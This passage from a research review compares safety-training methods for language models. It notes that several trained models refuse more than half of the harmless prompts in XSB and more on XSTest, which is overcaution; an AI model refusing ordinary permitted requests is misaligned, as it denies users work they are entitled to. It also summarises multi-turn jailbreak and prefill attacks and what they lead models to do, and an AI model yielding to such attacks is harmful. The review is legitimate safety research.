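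The MMLU scores are also a weak measure. The Llama models scored 28.5% to 35.5% before steering, and guessing among four options gives 25%. A fall to zero means they stopped producing readable answers, and is little evidence of lost knowledge. After ORPO, Qwen scored 49.5% or 57.0% at a steering strength of zero, depending only on which layers the researchers had prepared for steering.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved three goals at once: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can be strengthened without making the model less capable, and behaviour that developers can correct with small, local edits. The first and third goals conflict almost by definition, since a refusal spread over many components is hard to change by editing one of them.

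### Deciding before replying

The models in *ShallowDefend* write an assessment line and a decision line ("COMPLY" or "REFUSE") before each reply. Ma and colleagues trained them on attacks spread over several turns, in which no single message looks harmful. The researchers knew in advance which conversations were harmful, so they could use a simple rule for the reward. A model received 1 if its decision in the final turn was correct and a reply followed it, and 0 otherwise.

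The table gives results before and after this training. Safety is the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and MT-Bench rates conversation quality from 1 to 10.

| Model | Safe replies (%) | XSTest refused (%) | XSB refused (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.9 → 90.4 | 10.0 → 20.4 | 30.0 → 54.4 | 6.20 → 5.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1 → 93.4 | 7.2 → 26.4 | 15.6 → 56.8 | 6.08 → 7.36 |

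XSB, like XSTest, consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, and the trained models refused more than half of them. Qwen's gain on MT-Bench came almost entirely from the new prompt format, which raised the score to 7.33 before any training. Attacks written by people remained the hardest to resist. Llama replied safely to 58.5% of them and Qwen to 75.2%.

Average scores on six general benchmarks barely changed, which shows that training left the models' underlying knowledge intact. But Ma and colleagues ran the benchmarks without the chat template, so the models never wrote an assessment or a decision. The scores therefore don't measure how this new habit affects ordinary answers.

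The decision line contributed most to safety. In a version of the method where another model judged the replies, training Llama without that line made it less safe against human-written attacks than the undefended model. Training it without the assessment line reduced safety much less and mainly caused more needless refusals. Writing about the user's intent seems to help the model refuse the right requests, and committing to a decision makes it keep refusing under attack.

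Training also made the replies that followed the decision safer. When the researchers forced the decision to be "COMPLY", the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained ones mostly did not. When they forced "REFUSE" and then supplied the start of a harmful answer, the trained Llama resisted short openings but was more likely to continue the answer as the openings got longer. The trained Qwen did little better than the untrained one.

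The forced decisions show that the decision line helps to cause the reply, although it looks like a self-report. The model usually does what it wrote in the line, which agreed with outside judges' verdicts on the reply about as well as the judges agreed with one another. But a model can do this by keeping to a decision, which takes no special insight into itself. Gondil's test is more demanding because the model predicts a refusal in one conversation and faces the request in another.

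### What the studies measured

The table lists what each study measured besides safety.

| Method | General ability | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples (Qi and colleagues) | AlpacaEval | – |
| Constrained loss (Qi and colleagues) | Three fine-tuning tasks | – |
| Varied openings (Labunets) | – | – |
| Repeated removal (Coalson and Hong) | General benchmarks, MT-Bench | XSTest, Alpaca |
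| Extended refusals (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | MMLU, text prediction, coherence | – |
| SFT, reasoning and ORPO (Nguyen and colleagues) | MMLU (200 questions) | XSTest |
| Explicit decision (Ma and colleagues) | Six benchmarks, MT-Bench | XSTest, XSB |

None of these measures tests calibration, self-prediction or the detection of injected concepts, so they provide no direct evidence on whether deeper safety training helps or harms self-monitoring.

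### Two opposed predictions

Deeper refusal might interfere more with self-monitoring, because it involves more of the model's representations. The extended refusals offer some support for this prediction, with the reservations above. The number of directions alone is unlikely to be the problem, since even ten take up only 0.2% of a space with 4,096 dimensions. Interference depends on whether the new directions already carry other information. Coalson and Hong's training penalises changes in replies to everyday requests and to harmless requests that look harmful. Few of these requests are likely to ask about the model's internal state, so the training might not penalise changes in answers to questions that do.

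Needless refusals suggest a more likely form of interference, in which a model that has become quicker to refuse may also decline harmless questions about itself or deny that it notices anything. The model would be suppressing its reports, which would appear as a stricter criterion with the same sensitivity. This problem isn't specific to deeper methods, since plain SFT caused more needless refusals than training with reasoning did.

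The opposite prediction is that deeper refusal strengthens self-monitoring, because it makes the model act on its own assessment of harm. The work on jailbreaks and on *Any-Depth Alignment* showed that chat models often recognise harm and comply anyway. Training them to refuse in these cases would tie their behaviour more closely to an assessment they can already state, so they should get better at predicting their own refusals.

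Better predictions would not necessarily mean better self-monitoring, though. Gondil's results suggest that models predict their refusals largely by judging how harmful a request is. If harm determined refusal more reliably, that judgement would predict refusals more accurately, and so would any other model's judgement of harm. A written assessment can also be wrong. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, a Llama model trained with reasoning assessed a request for political misinformation as safe and complied.

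Both predictions could be right, each about a different ability. A model might become better at predicting its refusals but worse at detecting an injected concept, which seems to rely on other mechanisms. A fair test would train several versions of one model on the same requests, changing only whether the refusals are short, extended, preceded by an assessment or placed after a harmful opening. If the first prediction is right, sensitivity to injected concepts should fall as refusal gets deeper. If the second is right, each version should predict its own refusals better than another model trained on the same examples of its behaviour, and that advantage should grow as refusal gets deeper.

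Recovery training would need an extra control. It teaches a model to break off text that it did not write, which could make it look as if the model had become better at recognising prefilled replies. But every opening in the recovery examples is harmful, so the model can learn to react to the harm without detecting where the words came from. Testing with harmless prefills, as in the earlier study of prefilled replies, would help distinguish recognising a prefill from reacting to harm.
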